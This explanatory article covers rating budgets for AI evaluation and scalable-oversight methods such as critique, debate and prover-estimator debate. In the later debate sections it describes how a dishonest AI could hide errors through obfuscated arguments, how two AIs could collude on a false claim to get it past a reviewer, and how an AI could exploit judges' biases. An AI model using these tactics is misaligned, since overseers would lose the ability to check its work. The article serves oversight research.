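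An even spread would need 3,333 ratings to reach the same precision, so Neyman allocation saves only 10% of the ratings, even though B's disagreement rate is four times A's. Giving each item in B four times as many ratings as each item in A is too many, and the estimated average is then no better than with an even spread.

That allocation does suit a developer who wants equally precise scores for every item. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) has a similar aim for AI judges, whose scores also vary across repeated queries. It adapts the number of queries for each item to how much that item's scores vary, to keep the largest error small.

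Cost can reverse the advantage of contested items. If group B needed physicians who charge four times as much per rating, both groups should get the same number of ratings per item, because the square root of the cost ratio, which is 2, would cancel out the doubled spread.

When an AI judge also rates the items, additional human ratings help most where the AI predicts them badly. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a design in which the AI rates every item and people rate a random sample, which the developer uses to correct the AI's ratings. The number of human ratings should then depend on the part of their spread that the AI's ratings don't explain. If the AI's ratings explain a share $R^2$ of the variation in human ratings, the number of human ratings per item should be proportional to $\sqrt{1-R^2}$.

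One of Kim's examples has two groups of 500 items, with an $R^2$ of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. To match the precision of 200 human ratings without the AI, the best design needs 94 human ratings, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. Kim contrasts this with a design that needs 195, but which puts most of the human ratings where the AI is already reliable. By Kim's formula, sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101, so targeting reduces the number of ratings by only about 7%. Across Kim's comparisons with even sampling, the reduction reaches 12.9% when the two values of $R^2$ are 0.8 and 0.1, and is barely 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3.

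A poor AI judge replaces few human ratings, however many ratings it gives. In *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that retrieve documents to answer questions, adding 5,000 automated judgements to 200 human-labelled samples reduced the width of the confidence interval from 0.094 to 0.080. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, about 76 more human labels would have had the same effect.

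### Disagreements that more ratings do not settle

Neyman allocation depends only on how much raters disagree, not on why. It gives the most ratings per item to requests that divide people evenly, such as whether a chatbot should help with a video game about overthrowing the government. After 25 ratings, the developer knows the approval rate to within about 10 points. If the true split is even, the majority in any panel is a matter of chance. Another hundred ratings would make the estimate more precise but leave people just as divided, so the developer has to decide on a policy.

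When a fact is missing, such as whether the person asking about coffee has high blood pressure, more ratings mostly measure what raters assume about it. It would be cheaper to ask the user, or to have people rate the answer separately for each kind of user.

The rule also gives few ratings to items on which every rater makes the same mistake. Those items need a different kind of check, such as running the code or looking up a citation.

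A quality-control system therefore needs more options than collecting another rating. *JABER* (2026) describes a method for handling labels from people and AI models that share a bias. Given an existing label, the method can accept it, request another judgement to check it, get a new label that may replace it, refer the item for a final decision, or leave the item unresolved. Leaving the item unresolved suits a stable split among raters better than forcing a majority label.

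### More items or more raters per item

So far the developer has had a fixed set of 1,000 answers. Usually these are a sample, and the developer wants to know how good the AI's answers are in general. The developer then has to choose whether to use each additional rating on a new answer or on one that has already been rated.

Suppose the developer gets $K$ ratings for each item, an item costs $h$ to prepare and a rating costs $c$. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between items' true scores and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between raters' verdicts on the same item, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from

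$$K = \sqrt{\frac{h}{c}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

rounded to at least one. If new items cost nothing, one rating per item is always best, however much people disagree, because a new item reduces both kinds of variation. In HealthBench, the variance was about 0.113 within cases and 0.068 between them. If writing a case costs as much as ten physicians' marks, $K$ is about 4. If it costs the same as one mark, $K$ is about 1.

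*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this for a related aim, ranking AI systems. With the same number of ratings, judging each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than judging half as many documents twice each.

A developer who wants to know how opinions are distributed may need more ratings per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated comparisons between two AI models and found that 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few for many common measures. When the total number of ratings was fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could make the result more reproducible. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied tasks where raters choose categories instead of giving numerical scores. In every dataset, 1,000 ratings or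 fewer were enough to compare two models reliably on at least one measure, and the smallest set that was enough almost always had more than 10 ratings per item.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise this work with a comparison to restaurants. A thousand people can each try one meal, which gives an overall sense of quality, or 20 people can all try the same 50 meals, which gives a better sense of each dish. Korn and Welty recommend more items when a test only checks whether a model matches the majority, and more raters per item when the test has to capture the range of opinion.

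The recommendation also depends on the data. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) drew ratings for two simulated models from real datasets, then randomly altered 30% of one model's responses. The table shows the smallest total number of ratings tested that reliably identified the worse model, and the number of ratings per item that worked best with that total.

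| Dataset | What the test compares | Total ratings | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Majority labels | 5,000 | 40 |
| DICES | Shares of votes | 1,000 | 100 |
| Kumar and colleagues' toxic comments | Majority labels | 2,500 | 1 |
| Kumar and colleagues' toxic comments | Shares of votes | 1,000 | 20 |

These figures take into account that each rater judges many items, so one strict rater affects many ratings. When the simulation ignored this, 500 ratings, one fifth of the number in the table, seemed enough to compare majority labels on toxic comments.

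The design with 100 ratings per item covers only ten conversations, which was enough because the simulated flaw affected all conversations alike. A real chatbot may be dangerous only when users ask about, say, medicine doses, and a test with ten conversations could easily miss that. The simulations therefore probably overstate the case for more raters per item in a real safety test.

### Spreading ratings or concentrating them

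In a simulation reported in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, October 2026), spreading ratings out worked better than concentrating them. The simulation used three collections of conversations in which three people had labelled the emotion of each turn. It compared two policies at budgets from an average of half a vote per turn to two and a half. One spread the votes as evenly as possible, while the other gave three votes to some turns and none to the rest. Spreading did better in all 15 combinations of budget and collection, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

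However, the simulation measured success by how well a model predicted the emotion votes on the next turn of the conversation. On one collection, Wen and colleagues found little correlation between how well a model predicted a turn's own missing vote and how well it predicted the next turn's votes (0.27 with no votes revealed and 0.01 with one). The concentrated policy also apparently wasn't designed to pick out contested turns, so the result provides little evidence about concentrating ratings on items that people disagree about.

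A separate test in the same study measured how much extra votes on a turn help predict another person's vote on that turn. In one collection, the first vote raised the probability the model gave to the correct answer by about 79% (a geometric average), and the second raised it by another 25%. The gains were 78% and then 20% in the second collection, and 20% and then 7% in the third. The second vote helped less than the first in all three collections, which is a reason to get one vote on every item before getting three on any.

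Wen and colleagues also tried a policy that predicted how much another vote would help, using features available before anyone labelled the turn. It beat spreading votes evenly in all ten settings on two collections but not on the third, where the features carried little information. Simpler policies that sent votes to the turns with the most uncertain predictions had mixed results. Since predictors of disagreement are usually weak, a developer should test such a policy on past ratings before relying on it.

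*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* argues that controversial posts need more raters to capture the range of views, though it did not test this. The arithmetic supports the claim if the aim is to measure the split on each post. A post that divides people 50–50 needs 25 ratings to bring the standard error down to 10 percentage points, while one that divides them 95–5 needs only 5. The raters also have to represent the people whose opinion the developer wants to know.

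For a survey with many questions, spreading human answers evenly across the questions can again be better. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) compared asking people every question with asking them only some and using an AI model to help estimate the rest. Asking every question was better with all six AI models tested. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, the best version combined the real answers with simulated ones from Claude Fable 5.2 and was worth 81 human respondents per question.

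### Choosing training data for a reward model

For training data, the usual advice is to label many items once rather than fewer items several times. Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Lin and colleagues that recommends this. The advice should also apply to preference pairs, because a chatbot can write another pair of responses almost for free, so a first vote on a new pair would cost about as much as a second vote on an old one.

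With only one vote per pair, a developer can't tell whether the reward model gives clear preferences on pairs that divide people. One solution is to collect single votes on most training pairs and ten or more on each of a few hundred random pairs kept for testing. If the developer wants a distributional reward model, several votes on some training pairs would probably also help.

Active learning tries to choose the training items that will teach a model most. The developer trains a model on the labels collected so far, has people label the items on which it is least certain, and trains it again. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) identifies three assumptions that this procedure often makes: each item has one true label, annotators always give that label, and all labels cost the same.

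None of these has to hold for preferences. If people are evenly split over a pair, a model that has learned this will give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and so will a model with no information about the pair. The procedure may then spend its budget on pairs that divide people, where each extra vote improves the model very little. Labels also cost more when an item takes longer to read.

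Gruber and colleagues discuss proposals to match the model's uncertainty to the annotators' and to choose both which items to label and which annotators to ask. A model that is unsure about a pair still has something to learn if people agree on it, but may not if they are evenly split. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to know how people would vote, which is what the labels were meant to reveal. Gruber and colleagues offer a framework rather than an experiment. They also warn against circular reasoning, in which researchers call a task subjective because labels vary and then treat the variation as legitimate because the task is subjective.

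A developer can also use human labels to guide AI labelling. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a series of reward models, AI models labelled preference pairs using nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight labelled examples. An additional human label may then affect many AI labels, so a mistake in an example could spread.

### Sending uncertain items to another judge

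A developer can let an AI judge decide the easy items instead of paying people to rate everything. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system that starts with a cheap AI judge and moves to a more expensive one only when the first is not confident enough. If the last judge is not confident either, the system gives no verdict.

To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues prompt the judge several times, each time with a different set of earlier preferences as examples, and average the results. When the data allow, each set comes from a different human annotator. Confidence is therefore low when the simulated annotators disagree.

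The system then needs a threshold for accepting a verdict. Jung and colleagues take about 500 pairs with human labels and try thresholds, starting with the strictest. At each one, they calculate an upper limit on how often accepted verdicts contradict the human labels. For example, if 300 pairs pass a threshold and the judge contradicts the human label on 36 of them (12%), the upper limit is about 14.8% with 90% confidence. A developer who wants 85% agreement can accept this threshold and try lower ones until the limit exceeds 15%.

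GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time on pairs from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between chatbot responses. With a target of 85% agreement, the system gave verdicts on 63% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs. GPT-4, the most expensive judge, gave only 17.5% of the verdicts.

A developer could send the remaining 37% of pairs to people, but human ratings may not settle them. In an analysis with a 90% target, Jung and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair. On average, 81.5% of the votes matched the majority on pairs without an AI verdict, compared with 90.2% on the others. Random votes would match the majority 75% of the time with three voters and 69% with five. People were therefore not far above chance on the pairs without an AI verdict, many of which may be matters of taste.

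Newer AI judges make the same approach cheaper. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap judge, JEV, that returns only a verdict and its probabilities, and sends uncertain cases to GPT-6. On 1,610 preference pairs, JEV sent 31% to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the cost. On two new, harder kinds of task, JEV had to send 74% of cases to GPT-6 to match its accuracy.

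The method worked less well when an incorrect answer was written more elaborately than the correct one, because JEV was sometimes confident and wrong. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which other cheap AI judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. A developer who sends only uncertain items to people will miss these errors. Having people check a random sample of the confident verdicts would help. If they check 300 and find no errors, the developer can be about 95% sure that the error rate among confident verdicts is below 1%, assuming the checkers would have noticed any errors.

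*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), designed for labelling online shopping data, estimates whether an AI model can label an item directly, needs to reason about it first, or is likely to fail either way. It sends the likely failures to people.

### Choosing between human and AI judgements on safety tasks

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran the best recent test of routing on safety tasks, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items with reliable answers, such as whether an agent's plan was safe or a model was being deceptive. Majority votes of three people were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of items, the majority was right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect router would have been right on 78.0%.

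The routers that Shi and colleagues tested achieved almost none of this gain. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and other settings, even the best routing rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better single source. Perfect routing requires identifying when the AI is wrong, and the AI's stated confidence predicted this only moderately well (an AUC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini). The possible gain may also be smaller on other tasks, because Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and AI models often made mistakes.

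People still provided a more useful second opinion than another AI model did. Human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. People could correct the AI on a relatively large share of deception items and a small share of bias and fairness items. A developer with few human ratings might therefore use them on deception first, although these differences could be specific to the datasets.

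### Catching dangerous outputs

When the aim is to catch dangerous outputs, the value of another review depends on how likely the output is to be dangerous, how much harm it could do, and how likely the reviewer is to notice the danger. Disagreement between reviewers matters only insofar as it helps estimate these factors.

Suppose a developer can afford 500 more reviews. It could use them on 500 harmless chatbot replies, whose tone raters disagree about 40% of the time, or on 500 plans by an AI agent that one reviewer has already approved, 10 of which would destroy data. If a second reviewer notices half the dangers the first one missed, reviewing the plans will catch five dangerous ones. Neyman allocation, which assigns more reviews to groups whose ratings vary more, would put most of the reviews into the replies if reviewers rarely disagreed about the plans.

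If missing a danger would do far more harm than a delay, the developer should also investigate whenever even one reviewer objects, despite the additional false alarms.

How people review the plans matters too. Without help, the people in Shi and colleagues' study missed 10.3% of detailed unsafe plans. They missed 18.8% when an AI offered up to three possible answers with reasons, and 15.1% when it split the task into parts and answered most of them. Both kinds of help made them more accurate on safe plans. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, so the AI's help may not have caused the whole increase in missed unsafe plans. If it caused most of the increase, a developer who pays for more reviews but gives every reviewer the same AI's suggestions could lose much of the benefit.

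## Where critique and debate help human judges

In critique and debate, one AI looks for flaws in another's work and gives the reviewer something specific to check. An AI that suggests answers instead may lead the reviewer to miss unsafe plans.

### From a large question to a small one

In critique, one AI produces an answer, a second AI describes its flaws, and a judge reads both before deciding. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist.

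Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, lets the first AI reply. Two AIs defend opposite positions, usually over several rounds, and a judge decides which is right. A developer can use the verdicts to reward the AIs in training. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than to refute, so that AIs learn to win by telling the truth.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program:

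1. A second AI claims that one function in the change returns a wrong value for a certain input.
2. The first AI goes through the function line by line to show that the value is right.
3. The second AI disputes a single line, which relies on an outside code library.
4. The first AI cites the library's documentation.
5. The second AI replies that the company has a different version of the library installed.

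The judge now only has to look up a version number. Two people deciding whether to approve the whole change might disagree because they examined different parts of it, but they would be unlikely to disagree about the version. Debate could therefore reduce disagreement as well as error, if it narrows the dispute to a question somebody can answer. Whether it can do that depends on why the judges disagreed.

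### Hidden errors

Critique should help most when an answer contains an error that reviewers would recognise but probably not find on their own, but it may not reduce disagreement. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing an error, two reviewers disagree 18% of the time. If a critique raises that chance to 60%, they disagree 48% of the time, although each is much more likely to be right. Disagreement falls below 18% only if the critique raises the chance above 90%.

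In May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested whether a critic helps weak AI judges label answers for training. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then said whether it agreed and why. Many earlier experiments instead told each debater which side to take. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

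The table compares this with consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the AI that wrote the solution. The gain is in points on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves instead of summarising the arguments.

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
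|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. Judges in these pairs wrongly approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions, though the gain for the first pair shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to show whether the critic's advantage or the judge's checking matters more.

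Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In 94–99% of cases, judges who saw the later rebuttals gave the same verdict as judges who did not. For labelling answers, one critique therefore seems about as useful as a full debate and takes less effort.

Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on these labels. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) did use debate in training, with an AI judge giving a verdict after a solution, a critique and a rebuttal. Compared with ordinary AI feedback, this reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high marks by exploiting weaknesses in the grading.

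It is uncertain how far these results apply to people. A hurried reviewer may well accept or dismiss a critique without checking it, as the two weakest AI judges seem to have done. A developer can test for this by including some critiques that describe nonexistent errors. If reviewers accept most of these, they are adding little judgement of their own to the critic's.

### Missing facts

Debate can supply a missing fact only if one of the AIs knows it or can find it. In many early experiments, the debaters had read a story that the judge could not see, so part of the benefit came from debaters quoting relevant passages. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too.

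Results for human judges in these reading experiments were mixed. Two experiments in 2022 found that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people judged correctly 84% of the time after a debate between two humans and 74% of the time after hearing from a single human consultant, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. With AI debaters and consultants, the figures were 78% and 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason AI debate showed no clear benefit was that the AI debaters quoted less than half as much of the story as the human ones. In 2024, debates between more persuasive AI models did help people.

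Nearly all of these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers otherwise can't tell whether debate made the judges more accurate. The story also contained the answers. But if a user asks whether coffee is good for them, neither AI knows the user's blood pressure. A debate could still show that the answer depends on blood pressure, and the developer could then ask the user about it.

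*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger study of human judges. Its 507 participants judged claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic.

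| What participants did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the rise in the second row was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. It probably overstates the benefit, because that group happened to start well below the others. The percentages imply that the three groups who read debates had 92, 127 and 105 members. Together, they rose from 48% to 59%, which is probably a better estimate. The second row's final accuracy is also not clearly higher than the consultancy group's, since a 9-point difference between groups of 92 and 80 people could be due to chance.

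Disagreement may have been about as common after the debate as before. If all the claims were equally hard, two members of the second group would have disagreed 48% of the time before the debate and 49% afterwards, because the group's accuracy only rose from somewhat below 50% to somewhat above it.

The change matters more when judges vote. When Carro and colleagues combined participants into small panels and gave confident members more weight, the panels were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards. Discussing the claims with each other after the debate did not make participants more accurate (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it), so a developer might as well collect the votes separately. Of the judgements that participants were at least 75% confident in, 74% were correct, compared with 61% overall.

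The same debates did not consistently help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and these models probably knew many of the facts already. If so, results from AI judges may underestimate how much debate helps people who know little about the subject.

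Human verdicts also depend on presentation and speaking order. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A developer can have half of the judges read each debate in the opposite order, so that neither side gains on average from speaking first.

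### Different values

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges on disputed claims about COVID-19, some with mainstream beliefs about the disease and others sceptical of those beliefs. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% among mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptical ones. A single consultant who agreed with the judge's initial belief made almost no difference (60.0% before and 61.3% after).

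Debate helped both groups by the same amount, which is encouraging because each group might have believed whichever AI took its side. But the claims were controversial statements of fact with known answers, so the study does not test what happens when people accept the same facts and want different things.

One user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the United States government. Two AIs could debate whether the ideas would help a real plotter and whether similar plots appear in published novels. Judges might come to agree on both points and still disagree about whether a chatbot should help, with no narrower question left to debate. Each judge would then pick the AI whose position matched their own values. A developer who trained an AI on these verdicts would be teaching it the values of the particular judges they hired.

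Debate can still be useful here if it removes the factual part of the dispute. If half the raters refuse only because they think the ideas would help a plotter, evidence on that point may change their minds. The developer then knows how many people object to the game itself, which it needs to know to write a policy.

### Letting the AIs settle their dispute

Two AIs can try to find out which of them is wrong instead of arguing for fixed positions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) compared this approach with debate on 620 expert-level questions. Two strong AI models had given different answers to each question, and one of the two was right.

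In the collaborative version, each model looked for the crux, the premise or step where the two arguments diverged. It then kept its answer or adopted the other's. This continued until the models agreed or had taken five turns, and a weaker AI model read the exchange and gave the final answer. In the debate version, both models had to defend their original answers throughout. Neither version used human judges.

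| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who do not interact | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger model's answer | 64.6% |

Collaboration did much better than debate, but debate was a weak baseline. A judge who tossed a coin between the two answers would have been right half the time. On average, collaboration did slightly worse than always taking the stronger model's answer, although a developer may not know in advance which model is stronger. Collaboration reached 67.6% with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, against 64.9% for the better model alone, but 56.5% with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, against 64.4%.

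When the models agreed, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the models being overseen effectively made the decision. More than a third of the questions must have ended with both models agreeing on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are honestly trying to find the answer, but two AIs that wanted to get a false claim past a reviewer could agree on it.

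With stronger judges, debate was about 3 points more accurate than collaboration, so a human expert who can follow the arguments may learn more from a debate. A developer who prefers collaboration should at least keep the models' first answers. They show where the models disagreed before reaching consensus, and disagreement between models is one of the better signs that people will disagree too.

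### Arguments in which every step must hold

When nobody can observe the outcome, dividing a question may produce smaller questions that nobody can answer either. Suppose reviewers must say whether a patient would probably have lived if a doctor had ordered a scan a day earlier. An AI could divide this into the claims that the scan would have shown the bleeding, that a surgeon would have operated in time, and that the operation would have succeeded. Nobody can check any of these for this patient.

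All three claims have to be true. If they are independent, a reviewer who gives each an 80% chance should put the patient's chance of survival at 51%, and a colleague who gives each a 70% chance should put it at 34%. The two differ by ten points on each claim but disagree about whether the patient would probably have lived.

The problem gets worse as arguments get longer. The table shows the probability a judge should assign to a conclusion that rests on ten independent sub-claims. The middle column is for a conclusion that needs all ten to be true, and the last column is for one that needs any six.

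| Chance the judge gives each sub-claim | All ten needed | Any six enough |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 99.99% |
| 90% | 35% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 11% | 97% |

In the middle column, a judge who gives each sub-claim 95% will accept the conclusion and one who gives each 90% will reject it, although a five-point difference would be hard to notice in their answers. In the last column, all three judges accept the conclusion.

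An argument is stable if small errors about the sub-claims cause only small errors about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number $\rho$. If a judge has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong about each sub-claim, then

$$P(\text{wrong conclusion}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

and this has to hold however the errors are related to one another. For an argument that needs all ten sub-claims, $\rho$ is 10. A 5% chance of error on each can add up to a 50% chance of a wrong conclusion if no two errors ever occur together.

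In their example of a stable argument, a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. The conclusion would change only if flaws overturned a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. $\rho$ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

### Why debate needs stable arguments

Stability matters because a dishonest AI can hide an error by dividing its argument so that no one can tell which part is wrong. Beth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020. Suppose an AI claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. The AI divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Its opponent knows that one of these claims is false but cannot tell which without factoring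 the number, which could be impractical for any computer.

Prover-estimator debate, the procedure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, does not require the opponent to find the error:

1. One AI, the prover, gives an answer and divides its argument into sub-claims.
2. The other AI, the estimator, states how likely each sub-claim is to be true.
3. The prover chooses a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
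4. The two AIs repeat the process on that sub-claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns a reward if the estimator's probabilities turn out to be inconsistent with each other, or with the person's judgement, in the direction the prover named, and the estimator loses the same amount. Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true, and the prover can only pick one at random. Nine times out of ten that sub-claim is true and the estimator was wrong by just ten points, so a dishonest argument earns the prover very little.

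The estimator can use the same method against an honest argument. If a true conclusion needs all ten sub-claims, the estimator can express a little doubt about each and so deny the conclusion. The procedure cannot distinguish this argument from a dishonest one, so it rejects both. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument. The procedure therefore needs stable arguments to be useful, but even without them it protects against false answers on average over many questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), an outline of how a developer might argue that an AI is safe, relies on this procedure to handle obfuscated arguments.

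We don't yet know how many true answers the procedure would reject. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary for other researchers, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that a judge who gives each sub-claim a 90% probability should end up giving the conclusion about 95%. They show that such arguments exist when a claim has enough independent evidence behind it. Barnes commented that this rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. Barnes also said that the procedure does not solve the original examples of the problem. In debates Barnes had run between people, honest debaters ran into this problem, but Barnes thought they might have avoided it by relying more on separate lines of evidence.

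### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer procedure that makes the stability requirement explicit. The first AI divides its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The second AI can then show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the first AI loses at once. Otherwise, the second AI picks a sub-claim at random, with a higher chance for those that matter more, and the debate continues on that one. A person judges the last sub-claim.

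Suppose an AI claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and cites 66 of them as evidence. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the AI must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random then has at least a 26% chance of finding a mistake, and 11 such checks have at least a 96% chance. If the AI had instead cited exactly 50 papers, a single mistake would change the conclusion, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. The procedure lets the opponent reject this argument without checking every paper.

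With several rounds of division, the chance of catching a false answer is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of rounds. If $\rho$ is 4 and there are three rounds, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the error, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance. Checking everything would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgements if each claim had 99 sub-claims. Accepting more sensitive arguments is possible but expensive. If $\rho$ were 10, the developer would need about 3,000 debates for the same chance.

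Li and colleagues prove that no procedure can work with substantially fewer human judgements than theirs if it treats human judgement as a black box that takes a question and returns one answer. Their mathematics therefore does not model disagreement between judges.

### When judges disagree about the last question

Bowkis and colleagues object that people do not behave like this black box. Debate and similar methods rely on one person being able to give a clear and correct answer to each sub-question, but on hard-to-supervise tasks, some sub-questions will be matters of judgement. For example, a safety assessment may depend on how much evidence an experiment with a small test model provides about the model a developer wants to release, and experts can disagree about that. Narrow questions do not guarantee agreement either, since the HealthBench physicians disagreed about single criteria.

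Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing a task can still help if each sub-question is easier to judge correctly than the whole. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time about a whole report and 90% of the time about the one disputed point at the end of a debate. A majority of three independent judges would be right 65% of the time about the report and 97% about the point. The point also takes less time to judge, so the developer can use more judges for it. It is still unknown whether sub-questions in safety research are easier to judge.

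Even correct answers to the sub-questions may be hard to combine, because sub-claims are often not independent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new AI is safe but all rely on the same assumption about how AI systems behave. If there is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong, and that error would invalidate all ten papers, the conclusion can be no more than 90% likely. A judge who treats the papers as independent evidence and needs only six of them to be right would estimate that likelihood at 99.8%. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could tell if three pieces of evidence are independent.

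Judges may also share a bias. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Charlie Steiner described judges who always think pleasantly worded claims are probable. An AI that writes its own sub-claims could exploit this. Irving agreed that such a bias can spoil the result even if the debate works perfectly, and mentioned that people tend to be optimistic about new safety methods.

A developer should therefore record how the judges voted on the last question as well as which AI won. If nine judges split 5–4, rewarding the winner in full would train the AI on a result that a different panel could easily have reversed. Making the reward proportional to the vote would reduce this effect. If debates on the same subject keep ending in even splits, the developer can look at the last questions to see whether the judges lack a fact that somebody could find or whether they want different things.
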